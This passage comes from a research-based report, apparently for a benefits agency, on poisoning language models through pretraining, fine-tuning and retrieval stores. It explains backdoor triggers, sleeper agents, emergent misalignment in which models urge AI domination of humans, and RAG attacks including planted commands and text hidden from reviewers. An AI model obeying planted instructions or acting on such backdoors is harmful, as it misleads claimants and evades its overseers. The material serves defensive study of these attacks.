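Each figure is the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure favours the attacker, since an agent that issued the command on only 8 per cent of attempts would score about 93 per cent (1 − 0.92³²). Hu and colleagues defend it by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once, which seems fair for this kind of attack.

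Clean training did not remove the backdoor. It even made the backdoor usable, because the freshly pretrained model had not yet learned to work as an agent and rarely issued the command. After the first clean stage, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 92.0 per cent with the file path, and the next two stages hardly changed that score.

These results support the assumption, behind worries about the 250 documents, that a pretraining backdoor can last into a product. They do not show whether the number of documents required stays fixed as datasets grow, since all three models read the same amount of text. They also suggest that a more complicated behaviour requires more documents. The main dose was 100 million tokens, about 240 times Souly's. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. A dose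 20 times as large gave 0.8 per cent, so these figures are noisy, and each comes from a single training run. These runs used the rare string, which was the weaker trigger throughout, so the file path might have worked better at low doses.

Larger models kept more of this backdoor but less of the poison in the preference experiment. This may be because instruction data includes many ordinary questions, some of which may teach a model to compare products evenly, but almost nothing that involves a hidden trigger. This is only a guess, since the two teams used different models and training recipes.

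### Damage to ordinary text

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this by comparing poisoned and clean models on clean text. In models of about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

Δ(ε) = perplexity(poisoned) / perplexity(clean) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ

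Here ε is the share of poisoned tokens, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how fast the damage grows as ε increases. Ten times as much poison does a hundred times the damage if a is 2, but only about three times the damage if a is 1/2.

By a simple argument, the exponent a should be 2. A small share ε of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. Near its minimum, the error on clean text curves like the bottom of a bowl, so a small movement raises it in proportion to the square of the distance, or ε². Halder and colleagues prove this for any smooth problem with a well-defined minimum, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

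Their explanation is that a model learns much of what it knows from rare examples. They worked this out exactly for a simplified regression problem in which a number q describes how quickly extreme examples become rare. When each feature has few clean examples, the exponent is q/(q + 2), because a single poisoned example can dominate a feature. When clean examples are plentiful for every feature, they outweigh the poison and the exponent is 2 − 2/q. For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so halving the poison cuts the damage by about 29 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

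Halder and colleagues measured quality on clean text, not whether a backdoor works, and they used larger shares of poison than researchers who study attacks. Their results therefore neither support nor limit the fixed-number finding, and the first case does not establish why a rare trigger is so easy to poison. Their proofs cover the regression problem, and applying them to language models requires assumptions that Halder and colleagues leave for future work.

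### What a buyer inherits

An agency that buys a pretrained model inherits the effects of training documents it will never see, and benchmark scores give little warning of a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoored Pythia model scored within 1 percentage point of the clean version on eight standard benchmarks. Hu and colleagues pretrained poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, their agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

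A planted preference is easier to find than a backdoor because it shows up in ordinary use. If testers think of the right subject, they can ask the same question with the names or outcomes swapped and count how often the model favours one side. To find a backdoor, they would have to guess the trigger, and the file path that worked best for Hu and colleagues looks normal. The backdoor also worked with paths that were not in the poisoned data, so even a list of known bad strings would miss some triggers.

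The agency also depends on the vendor's later training, which in these experiments removed most of the planted preferences in the larger models but had almost no effect on the agent backdoor. Changing vendors may not help much if both vendors trained on the same public crawl.

The harm a backdoor can do depends on what the agency lets the model do. The SSA chatbot answers questions, so the worst result is a false or garbled reply. An agent that reads claimants' letters and updates their records is more exposed, since a letter could contain the rare trigger string. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents with few privileges in an isolated environment, allowing only approved commands, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These controls check the command itself, so nobody needs to know the trigger. They don't protect against a false statement about waivers, which involves no command.

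## What poisoned fine-tuning data does to a model

Fewer people handle fine-tuning data than web text. An agency or its integrator collects perhaps a few thousand to a hundred thousand examples, each pairing a request with the reply the model should learn to give. Most outsiders cannot add examples directly. People who can have an advantage over someone trying to poison web text through blog comments, because their examples are in the exact format the model learns to imitate.

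### Where the examples come from

| Source | What it supplies | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' labels | Answers written to order, ratings of replies | Annotators, their employer, anyone with a stolen annotator account |
| Help-desk logs | Staff questions and the answers they got | Help-desk staff, administrators of the ticket system |
| Past correspondence | Letters from the public and the agency's replies | Letter writers and records staff, for the replies |
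| User feedback | Approvals, complaints and corrections | Anyone who can use the assistant |
| Public datasets | General requests and replies | The original authors, later maintainers, whoever controls the download page |
| Text written by another model | Large numbers of cheap examples | Whoever trained or instructed that model |

A claimant who writes to the Social Security Administration can put any phrase in the letter, but an employee writes the reply, so the claimant alone cannot teach a false rule to a model fine-tuned on these letters and replies. Outsiders have more influence if the agency trains on answers that users approved, because a group of users can approve false ones.

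Contractors control both the request and the reply. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than the poisoning of web data. The table therefore shows who has access but does not show how often anyone abuses it.

### A backdoor from a few dozen examples

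In 2023, Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned examples in instruction data to make an older model, T5, treat chosen phrases as negative. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted "sleeper agent" backdoors in a model from Anthropic's Claude family, and the backdoors persisted through standard safety training. These early experiments did not establish how much clean data it takes to counteract poisoned data.

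Souly and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They wanted the model to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Each training set contained ordinary requests with helpful replies, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and harmful answers. The last two groups were always the same size. The refusals presumably helped the attack by teaching the model to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present.

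The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, as in pretraining. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The researchers fitted a curve to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this curve, a 50 per cent success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 (1.7 per cent) and about 20 in a set of 100,000 (0.02 per cent), so the number needed barely grows with the size of the set. The curve is only a rough guide. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit, and one model they examined closely had a success rate of 96 per cent, above the curve's maximum of 86 per cent.

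That model had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger, and still refused 93 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced the trigger with similar-looking words.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, and trained that model to switch from English to German after the trigger. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate for German passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 0.09 per cent of the largest dataset.

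The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the training settings. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80 per cent success from 90 to 20. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data. Placing them only at the end had little effect if the learning rate declined over the run. An annotator usually can't choose the order of the examples but doesn't need to, because developers routinely shuffle their data, which spreads the poison out.

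An attacker at a benefits agency would more likely want the model to refuse to answer waiver questions that mention a certain form number. Souly and colleagues didn't test this attack, but it should be no harder than the one they tested, since it would not have to override the model's safety training.

### Slanted answers without a trigger

Poison without a trigger affects every answer on a subject, so it can harm more people. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training data could change a model's opinion of a subject that the data never openly discussed. The researchers had a model with a hidden preference write short, ordinary-looking replies to everyday requests, then fine-tuned other models on those replies. They asked each tuned model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on a clean version of the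 same data almost never named the target of that preference.

The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named it after the researchers applied three treatments to the poisoned data. The comparison is random removal of a tenth of the examples.

| Target | Random tenth removed | Filtered by an AI judge | Every reply paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
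| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge, another language model, was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked. It still flagged no more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples for any target, and the filters flagged a similar share of clean data. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless but did not formally test human reviewers.

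In this attack, the proportion of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean; both sets were 40% poisoned. This contrasts with Souly's result, perhaps because each clean reply pulls a general slant back toward neutral but hardly affects a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues don't establish the cause.

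The main runs used datasets that were entirely poisoned, so this attack suits a supplier who writes the whole dataset better than an annotator who slips in 200 records. The attack also worked better when the examples made open-ended requests. Requests for a story, for example, gave success rates above 50 per cent, while moderately open requests stayed below 20 per cent. A set of short answers about waiver rules would probably give a model less of a slant than a set of freely written letters.

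Training a model on plainly incorrect answers is closer to the false-deadline case than giving it a fondness for Ronald Reagan. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on data that was just 10 per cent incorrect sharply reduced its accuracy and safety. The paper compares the fine-tuned model with the original GPT-4o, but fine-tuning can lower test scores even when the data is clean, so the wrong answers may not account for the whole drop. In a set of 20,000 records, 10 per cent would be 2,000 bad ones, many more than a backdoor seems to need.

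### Narrow data, broad changes

Bad examples on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code without comment. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. In answer to questions unrelated to code, it also began to give violent advice and claim that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to eight selected questions 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. After the same fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

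Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the request explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security lesson. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns something about the apparent intent behind the answers. If so, training a model on letters that quietly mislead claimants could do more damage than just teaching it the false rules in them. Other teams have produced the effect with subtly harmful legal and medical advice.

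Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models. Estimates of how much poisoned data it takes also vary. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which at least 75 per cent of the examples had to be insecure code, far above the 10 per cent at which GPT-4o's safety fell in the incorrect-answer experiment. Some of this disagreement may come from how the effect is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the reported rate depends on the dataset, the model, the training set-up, the judge and its scoring thresholds, and that a model that has merely become less capable can look misaligned.

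Most of these experiments used answers written by another model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models trained on wrong answers written by people became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned before fine-tuning. Careless help-desk answers may therefore be less likely to cause broad misalignment than a large batch of wrong answers generated by a model.

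### Traits hidden in model-written text

Text generated by a model carries a further risk, because it can pass on the model's traits even when its content is unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They told one model to prefer owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model, after training on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

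The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. Cloud and colleagues took a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained a student on its number lists, after removing 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. About 10 per cent of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned. When they instead used the teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only correct and harmless ones, about 8 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent for the controls.

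Cloud and colleagues also proved that a basic form of this effect occurs in any neural network, provided that the teacher and student start with the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights move by a small step d_T while it learns a trait. Its output for some input then changes by about J d_T, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects that output. In the simplest case, the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's:

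d_S = η Jᵀ J d_T

Here η is the step size. Multiplying the two steps together gives

d_S · d_T = η ‖J d_T‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. The argument holds only if the two models share a starting point, because otherwise J would differ between them. The experiments were consistent with this: traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched origins, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

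An integrator who uses a vendor's large model to write examples for fine-tuning a copy of that same model meets this condition. However, the effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tied it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. The effect was strongest when the correction was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

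The effect also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. In one test on Alibaba's Qwen model, the untuned model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers. The tuned model did so in 50.4 per cent when the instructions matched those used in training, and in 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed them. This is only partly reassuring for an agency, because an integrator may well train the assistant with the same instructions it will later use.

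Draganov's slanted data passed a preference between unrelated models, for example from Google's Gemma to GPT-4.1, so shared weights can't explain the transfer. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different companies learn similar associations between subjects and turns of phrase, but they have not identified which associations carry the preference.

### What a random sample finds

Suppose a contractor supplies 20,000 examples for the benefits assistant and 200 of them are bad. Each bad record asks about waiving an overpayment, mentions one obsolete form number and ends with a polite statement that the office cannot consider the request. The bad records make up 1 per cent of the set, so a random sample of 300 will contain about three on average. The chance that it contains none is

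(1 − 200/20,000)³⁰⁰ = 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

The sample will almost certainly include a bad record, but the reviewer still has to recognise it. The agency does turn down some requests, so a single polite refusal looks like something an employee might have written. If a reviewer recognises a bad record only one time in ten, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95 to about 26 per cent.

| Bad records in 20,000 | Average number in a sample of 300 | Chance of sampling at least one | Chance of a catch if reviewers recognise one in ten |
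|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 95% | 26% |
| 50 | 0.75 | 53% | 7% |

The second row is closer to the number Souly and colleagues needed. Raising the sample to about 1,200 records would bring the chance of including at least one of the 50 back to 95 per cent, but it would not make any of them look more suspicious. The sign of poisoning is that the same form number always leads to a refusal, and a reviewer who reads three of these records among 297 others is unlikely to notice the pattern. Sampling works much better for catching careless contractors' errors, which are common and easy to recognise.

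### Why the model still passes its tests

If a share p of the test questions contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

(1 − p) × accuracy without the trigger + p × accuracy with it

Suppose the assistant answers 95 per cent of ordinary questions correctly and fails every time the obsolete form number appears. If one test question in 2,000 mentions that form, the score drops by less than 0.05 percentage points, which is too small a change for anyone to investigate.

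Fine-tuning itself can change scores much more than this, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Souly and colleagues tested the original Llama model, a version tuned on 1,000 clean examples, and a version tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned. They used 100 questions from each of three standard tests, two on school science (ARC) and one on everyday physical reasoning (PIQA).

| Test | Original | Tuned on clean data | Tuned on poisoned data |
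|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA | 76% | 58% | 69% |

An agency choosing between the two tuned models on these scores would have picked the one with the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the backdoored model's training data was more varied. They attribute part of both drops to the models' difficulty answering with just a letter, since their training examples had no multiple-choice questions.

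Safety tests also have gaps. Betley's insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test that only counts refusals could pass them. Asking models directly about their favourite things worked better against Draganov's simplest attack. A judge flagged the slanted model as suspicious in every evaluation, compared with 30 per cent for a clean model. The method worked much less well on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

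### What later clean training removes

Training examples that directly oppose a backdoor weakened it in GPT-3.5-turbo, as they had in Pythia. In Souly's models that switch to German, about 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate to below 30 per cent, though not to zero.

Ordinary clean data removes a backdoor more slowly. When the researchers put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of training, the backdoor was almost gone after 100,000 clean examples. The contractor's whole set in the example above is a fifth of that size. Clean fine-tuning failed to remove the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining, so its success against one backdoor is weak evidence that it will work against another.

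Emergent misalignment seemed easier to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that stopping the fine-tuning early usually prevented it altogether and reduced performance on the intended task by less than 10 per cent. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping, because their Qwen models kept getting better at writing insecure code after the misalignment had begun.

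Further training may hide bad behavior without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), some models trained further on helpful and harmless examples passed the usual safety tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the original bad data. Mixing clean examples with the bad ones could have the same result. For a benefits assistant, the cue might be the layout of a particular letter or a phrase that one contractor used often.

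If an agency retrains a poisoned model on clean data and its test results improve, the agency can't tell whether it has removed the bad behaviour or restricted it to prompts its tests don't include. Fine-tuning the vendor's original model again without the contractor's records would avoid this problem.

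## How a planted document changes the answer of a retrieval system

A planted document can change an answer as soon as a retrieval system indexes it, even though the model's weights remain as the vendor supplied them. Poisoned training data can take effect only after someone trains a model on it.

Two things have to happen. The search must return the planted chunk for the question that interests the attacker, and the model must then adopt the chunk's claim over whatever the other chunks and its own training suggest. The chance of success is the product:

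P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

Both terms assume that the document is already in the knowledge base.

### A worked example

Suppose the claims representative asks how long a claimant has to request a waiver, and the system gives the model five chunks. The five best genuine chunks have similarities of 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71. A planted memo with a similarity of 0.75 takes fourth place and pushes out the chunk at 0.71. More generally, the search retrieves a planted chunk p for a question q when

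similarity(q, p) > τₖ

Here k is the number of chunks the system keeps, and τₖ is the similarity between the query and the kth-best genuine chunk, in this case 0.71. An attacker who can't see the store doesn't know τₖ, but a memo on exactly the subject of the query will often have a higher similarity.

Suppose the planted chunk has an 80 per cent chance of being retrieved. When it is, the model reads the false ten-day deadline alongside four genuine chunks, some of which may not mention timing. If the model then adopts the false deadline half the time, the attack succeeds in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of cases.

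An attacker who can plant five memos is much more likely to succeed. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of retrieval, planted memos fill at least three of the five places 94 per cent of the time. Suppose the model adopts the false deadline 95 per cent of the time when most of the chunks state it, and half the time when only one or two do. The attack succeeds in about 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.5 ≈ 92 per cent of cases. These probabilities are illustrative, and in practice retrieval would not be independent, because similar memos would tend to rank high or low together.

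### Five texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that most later ones build on or compete with. They used three public collections of questions, each with its own document store. They picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection and had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer to each. They then planted five texts per question. Their attacker could not see the store, the search model or the language model. The table gives the results when Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, first with each collection's own store and then with a larger one built from all of English Wikipedia.

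| Question set | Passages in its own store | Attack success | Success among 21.0 million passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 94% |

An attack counted as a success if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply. The researchers got similar rates when they read a sample of replies themselves. With seven other language models, including GPT-4, the attack succeeded between 88 and 98 per cent of the time in the original stores. Giving the attacker full knowledge of the search model made little difference.

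Without any attack, the system answered only 70 per cent of the Natural Questions targets correctly, so some of the attack's 97 successes replaced an answer that was already wrong. But at least 67 must have replaced a correct one.

Zou and colleagues also tested planted texts that met only one of the two conditions. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| What the planted texts did | Share of the five places they filled | Attack success |
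|---|---|---|
| Matched the question but made no claim | 100% | 3% |
| Pushed the model toward the answer but did not match the question | 0% | 2% |
| Stated the false answer, with no special effort to match the question | 48% | 69% |
| Met both conditions | 96% | 97% |

The third row should worry an agency most, because those texts were ordinary false statements, yet on HotpotQA they succeeded for every question. A text about the right subject often matches the question without further effort, so an honest mistake that staff copied into several memos could do the same damage.

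Across 1,000 other questions, the search returned a planted text 0.3 per cent of the time, and no answers changed. An agency that tests its assistant on a general set of questions would therefore probably not detect the planted texts.

### Why a large store gives little protection

Five texts are about 0.0002 per cent of a store of 2.7 million, but that share is a poor measure of the danger. The model reads only the five chunks closest to the question, so a planted chunk competes only with genuine chunks about the same thing. Adding a million pages on veterans' hospitals doesn't raise τₖ for a question about overpayment waivers.

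For the MS-MARCO questions, the attack did slightly better in the Wikipedia store than in the original one, although the Wikipedia store was more than twice the size. The original store held web pages gathered with a search engine, so presumably more of them were close to each question.

By the same reasoning, an attacker should find it easier to falsify a rule that appears in only one or two genuine documents than one that dozens of manuals and memos explain. For the rarer rule, the fifth-best genuine chunk will be about something else, so a planted memo needs only modest similarity to the query to outrank it.

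The attacker doesn't need to guess the exact wording of the question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question in five ways, the attack's success rate fell only to between 79 and 93 per cent, depending on the collection.

Retrieving more chunks gives only limited protection. With 50 chunks instead of five, the genuine ones outnumbered the planted ones by about nine to one, but the attack on HotpotQA still succeeded 41 per cent of the time. Evidently, the model doesn't simply give the answer that most chunks support. An attacker who can plant more than five texts can also partly restore the attack's success rate.

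### One document instead of five

Planting five texts on one subject makes the attack easier to notice, and some attackers will be able to plant only one. CorruptRAG, an attack from 2025, and AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), each use a single text. AuthChain also targets questions whose answers depend on several linked facts.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these attacks with its own, allowing each attack one planted document per question. Like CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG presents the false answer as a recent change to the accepted one, but it also gives a reason for the change. It succeeded on 86 to 91 per cent of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, 74 to 80 per cent from HotpotQA and 61 to 63 per cent from MS-MARCO, depending on which of four small language models wrote the answers.

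These rates are not comparable with Zou's, because the stores were tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed at most 127 genuine passages and 100 planted documents, one for each question, so almost half the store was poison. The MS-MARCO store was more realistic, with 9,139 genuine passages and about 1 per cent poison, and there the planted documents reached the model less often in all the attacks.

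The MS-MARCO results can also be used to roughly separate the two conditions. We can estimate how often the model's answer repeated the claim when the search returned a planted document by dividing the success rate by the share of questions for which this happened. The figures below are for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Attack, one document per question | Retrieved | Succeeded | Succeeded ÷ retrieved |
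|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 34% | 39% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 83% | 31% | 37% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a model | 83% | 62% | 75% |
| AuthChain | 77% | 55% | 71% |
| ToxicRAG | 66% | 63% | 95% |

PoisonedRAG's document reached the model most often and ToxicRAG's least often, yet ToxicRAG succeeded nearly twice as often as PoisonedRAG. The last column is probably slightly too low, because the retrieval figure counts any planted document, including one written for a different question. The results still suggest that with only one planted document, its content matters more than a retrieval rate a few points higher.

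The ranking of the best attacks is less certain. Lu and colleagues ran each comparison once, and may not have tested every attack on the same questions. In a separate test of search models, ToxicRAG scored 71 per cent on Natural Questions under what appear to be the same settings, against 88 per cent in the main comparison. That gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the runner-up in any test.

### A trigger word instead of a fixed question

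All of these attacks require the attacker to choose the question in advance. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, let the attacker choose only a word or name, such as a brand or a public figure, and affect any question that contains it. The planted document must then satisfy two requirements at once:

similarity(q with the trigger, p) > τₖ
similarity(q without the trigger, p) < τₖ

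This amounts to a backdoor that requires no training. Tests that don't use the trigger never retrieve the document, and inspecting the model would not reveal the attack because the weights are clean. An attacker has to design the document deliberately to meet both requirements. When the researchers only repeated the trigger many times in a document, the search never returned that document.

Phantom's document also contains a command for the model, so it combines poisoning with prompt injection. The researchers used it to make systems refuse to answer, give a hostile opinion, insult the user or reveal the other retrieved passages. If the assistant can send email, the document can include a command to email those passages to the attacker. In an attack on a benefits office, a form number might trigger a polite refusal, much as in the fine-tuning backdoor.

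Chaudhari and colleagues tested 13 triggers on seven language models. They designed the documents using open models whose internals they could inspect, then found that the attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Without knowing its internal workings, they also attacked Chat with RTX, an Nvidia program that answers questions from the files on a user's computer. The attack made the program give biased opinions and reveal passages it had retrieved.

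Defenders have given much less attention to attacks that work across many questions. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 covered attacks on questions or records the attacker could not specify beforehand, though some of these attacks were meant to extract documents rather than change answers. Only 2 of the 56 defence studies dealt mainly with attacks whose targets could not be specified beforehand.

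### Shared files and hidden text

A program like Chat with RTX searches whatever is on the user's disk, so an attacker can try to plant a file there by email or through a malicious download. In an office, a colleague's shared folder can serve the same purpose. Xu and colleagues describe ConfusedPilot as such an attack, in which a planted document carries instructions into a company's assistant.

Suppose a regional office has an assistant that searches every file its user may open. An employee, or an intruder with that employee's password, writes a memo containing the false ten-day deadline and an instruction for the assistant to disregard other guidance on waivers, then saves it in the shared folder. The next colleague who asks about waivers may get the false deadline, with a link to a memo from her own office. The access controls have worked correctly, because the employee's account had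 permission to save the file and the colleague had permission to read it. Those controls protect confidential documents, but they don't check whether a document is accurate.

A colleague who opened that memo could see the false deadline. PhantomText, another attack in the survey by Xu and colleagues, hides the planted text from people by exploiting the software that loads files into the store. This software extracts the text stored in the file, which can differ from what a person sees on the screen. A reviewer may therefore approve a document without seeing the sentence that the assistant will later rely on. Reviewing the extracted text instead of the displayed page would expose the planted sentence.

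### Stores organised as graphs

Some systems give the model information extracted from the documents instead of the original passages. In GraphRAG, a language model first extracts people, things and the relationships between them into a network called a knowledge graph. Software then groups closely connected entries into communities and summarises each community. When someone asks a question, local search looks for individual entries that match it, and global search looks for whole communities that match.

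Extracting a graph from the documents adds a step at which an attack can fail, since the planted claim must enter the graph where the search will find it. Commands usually don't survive extraction because they contain no facts. A false statement may survive, but if it has few links to the rest of the graph, it ends up in a small community that ranks low.

*KEPo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on these systems. Like ToxicRAG, the attack connects the false claim to true facts through an invented history, so that the claim joins a genuine community instead of standing alone. The table shows average success over three question sets, two of which require reasoning about stories and medicine.

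| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 61.7% |

LightRAG and HippoRAG 2 are also graph-based. All the graph-based designs weakened all three attacks, and global search in GraphRAG weakened them most. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of planted text, which rarely dominates the summary of a whole community. But global search suits broad questions. A claims representative who needs one deadline would more naturally use local search, where KEPo lost less than 8 points compared with ordinary retrieval.

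Screening the retrieved text for suspicious commands lowered KEPo's success rate on the story questions only slightly, from 41.6 to 41.0 per cent, presumably because an invented history contains no commands.

### Why a model accepts a false claim

Builders add retrieval partly so that new documents can override what the model learned. When a benefit rule changes, the assistant should apply the new rule even though its training data describes the old one. Zou and colleagues attacked a system whose prompt told the model to answer from the retrieved text, or to say it didn't know if the answer wasn't there. A model that follows this instruction will answer from a false memo for the same reason it answers from a genuine update.

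Chen and colleagues note that a model can sometimes correct a retrieved claim that plainly contradicts something it knows, especially on factual questions. If a planted document gives a false name for a famous company's chief executive, many pages of the model's training text contradict it. If the document gives a false deadline for something set in an internal memo, the model may have nothing to check it against because it has never seen the real deadline, and only another retrieved chunk can contradict the false one.

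Chen and colleagues try to measure how badly a planted claim fits with known facts by using conditional perplexity:

perplexity(claim | facts) = p(claim | facts)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the claim. A high value means the claim is surprising given the facts. They argue that an invented history lowers the value because each step follows plausibly from the one before. This argument is only partly convincing. It assumes that the history is more probable than the bare claim. The measure is also an average over tokens, so a long stretch of predictable text lowers it even if the false claim at the end is as implausible as before.

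Experiments by Lu and colleagues give the idea more support. In LightRAG's local search on the story questions, the attack's success rate fell from 63.3 to 36.6 per cent when they removed the invented history. But the history also affects where the claim is placed in the graph, so the drop may reflect worse retrieval as well as less willingness to adopt the claim. In ordinary retrieval, KEPo did no better than PoisonedRAG, which seems to conflict with ToxicRAG's large advantage over PoisonedRAG. Lu's limit of one planted document per question may explain the difference, since no other planted document supports the claim against the genuine ones. Lu and colleagues say that their results don't establish why a model chooses one claim over another.

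Checking that retrieved text is relevant offers limited protection. Two designs that do this, Self-RAG and CRAG, only reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to between 73 and 87 per cent, probably because the planted texts were relevant. The attack succeeded less often, 52 to 72 per cent of the time, against an agent that could search several times before answering. Rerankers and mixed search methods can also stop some planted text from reaching the model. An attacker who changes one figure in a genuine memo avoids many of these obstacles, because the rest of the memo fits the question and the known facts.

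None of these experiments used the most capable models now available. Such models may be better at detecting that two chunks disagree or that a supposed rule change is implausible. But if an obscure deadline appears only in the agency's own documents, and the one document retrieved about it is false, even a more capable model would have little to check it against.

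## How much of the attack survives chunking, reranking and mixed search

Most reported success rates come from test systems simpler than those an agency would deploy, and they can vary widely with the test. Zou and colleagues reported 97 per cent success for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. Qian (2026) re-ran the attack under stricter conditions in *SilentRetrieval*, and it succeeded 48.2 per cent of the time. Qian planted one text per question instead of five, and had GPT-4 judge whether the reply endorsed the false answer, whereas Zou and colleagues counted any reply that contained it. The document store and the language model also differed, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed to the drop.

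A deployed system may also cut documents into chunks, run a keyword search beside the embedding search, and rerank the results. The chance of success then has more terms than in the two-part formula for a simple system:

P(success) = P(intact) × P(retrieved | intact) × P(kept | retrieved) × P(adopted | kept)

"Intact" means at least one chunk contains both the false claim and enough context to match the question. "Kept" means that chunk is among those passed to the model after reranking. If each of the four terms were 80 per cent, the attack would succeed 41 per cent of the time. But all four depend on how the attacker writes the text, and a passage that clearly answers the question may do well at every stage.

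### Cutting documents into chunks

Suppose a planted memo opens with a paragraph about overpayment waivers and says further down that "requests must arrive within ten days". If the software splits the memo between those passages, neither chunk is much use to the attacker, because the deadline is separated from the text that matches a question about waivers.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured this loss by comparing the best chunk with the whole document:

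signal retention = highest similarity(q, chunk) / similarity(q, whole document)

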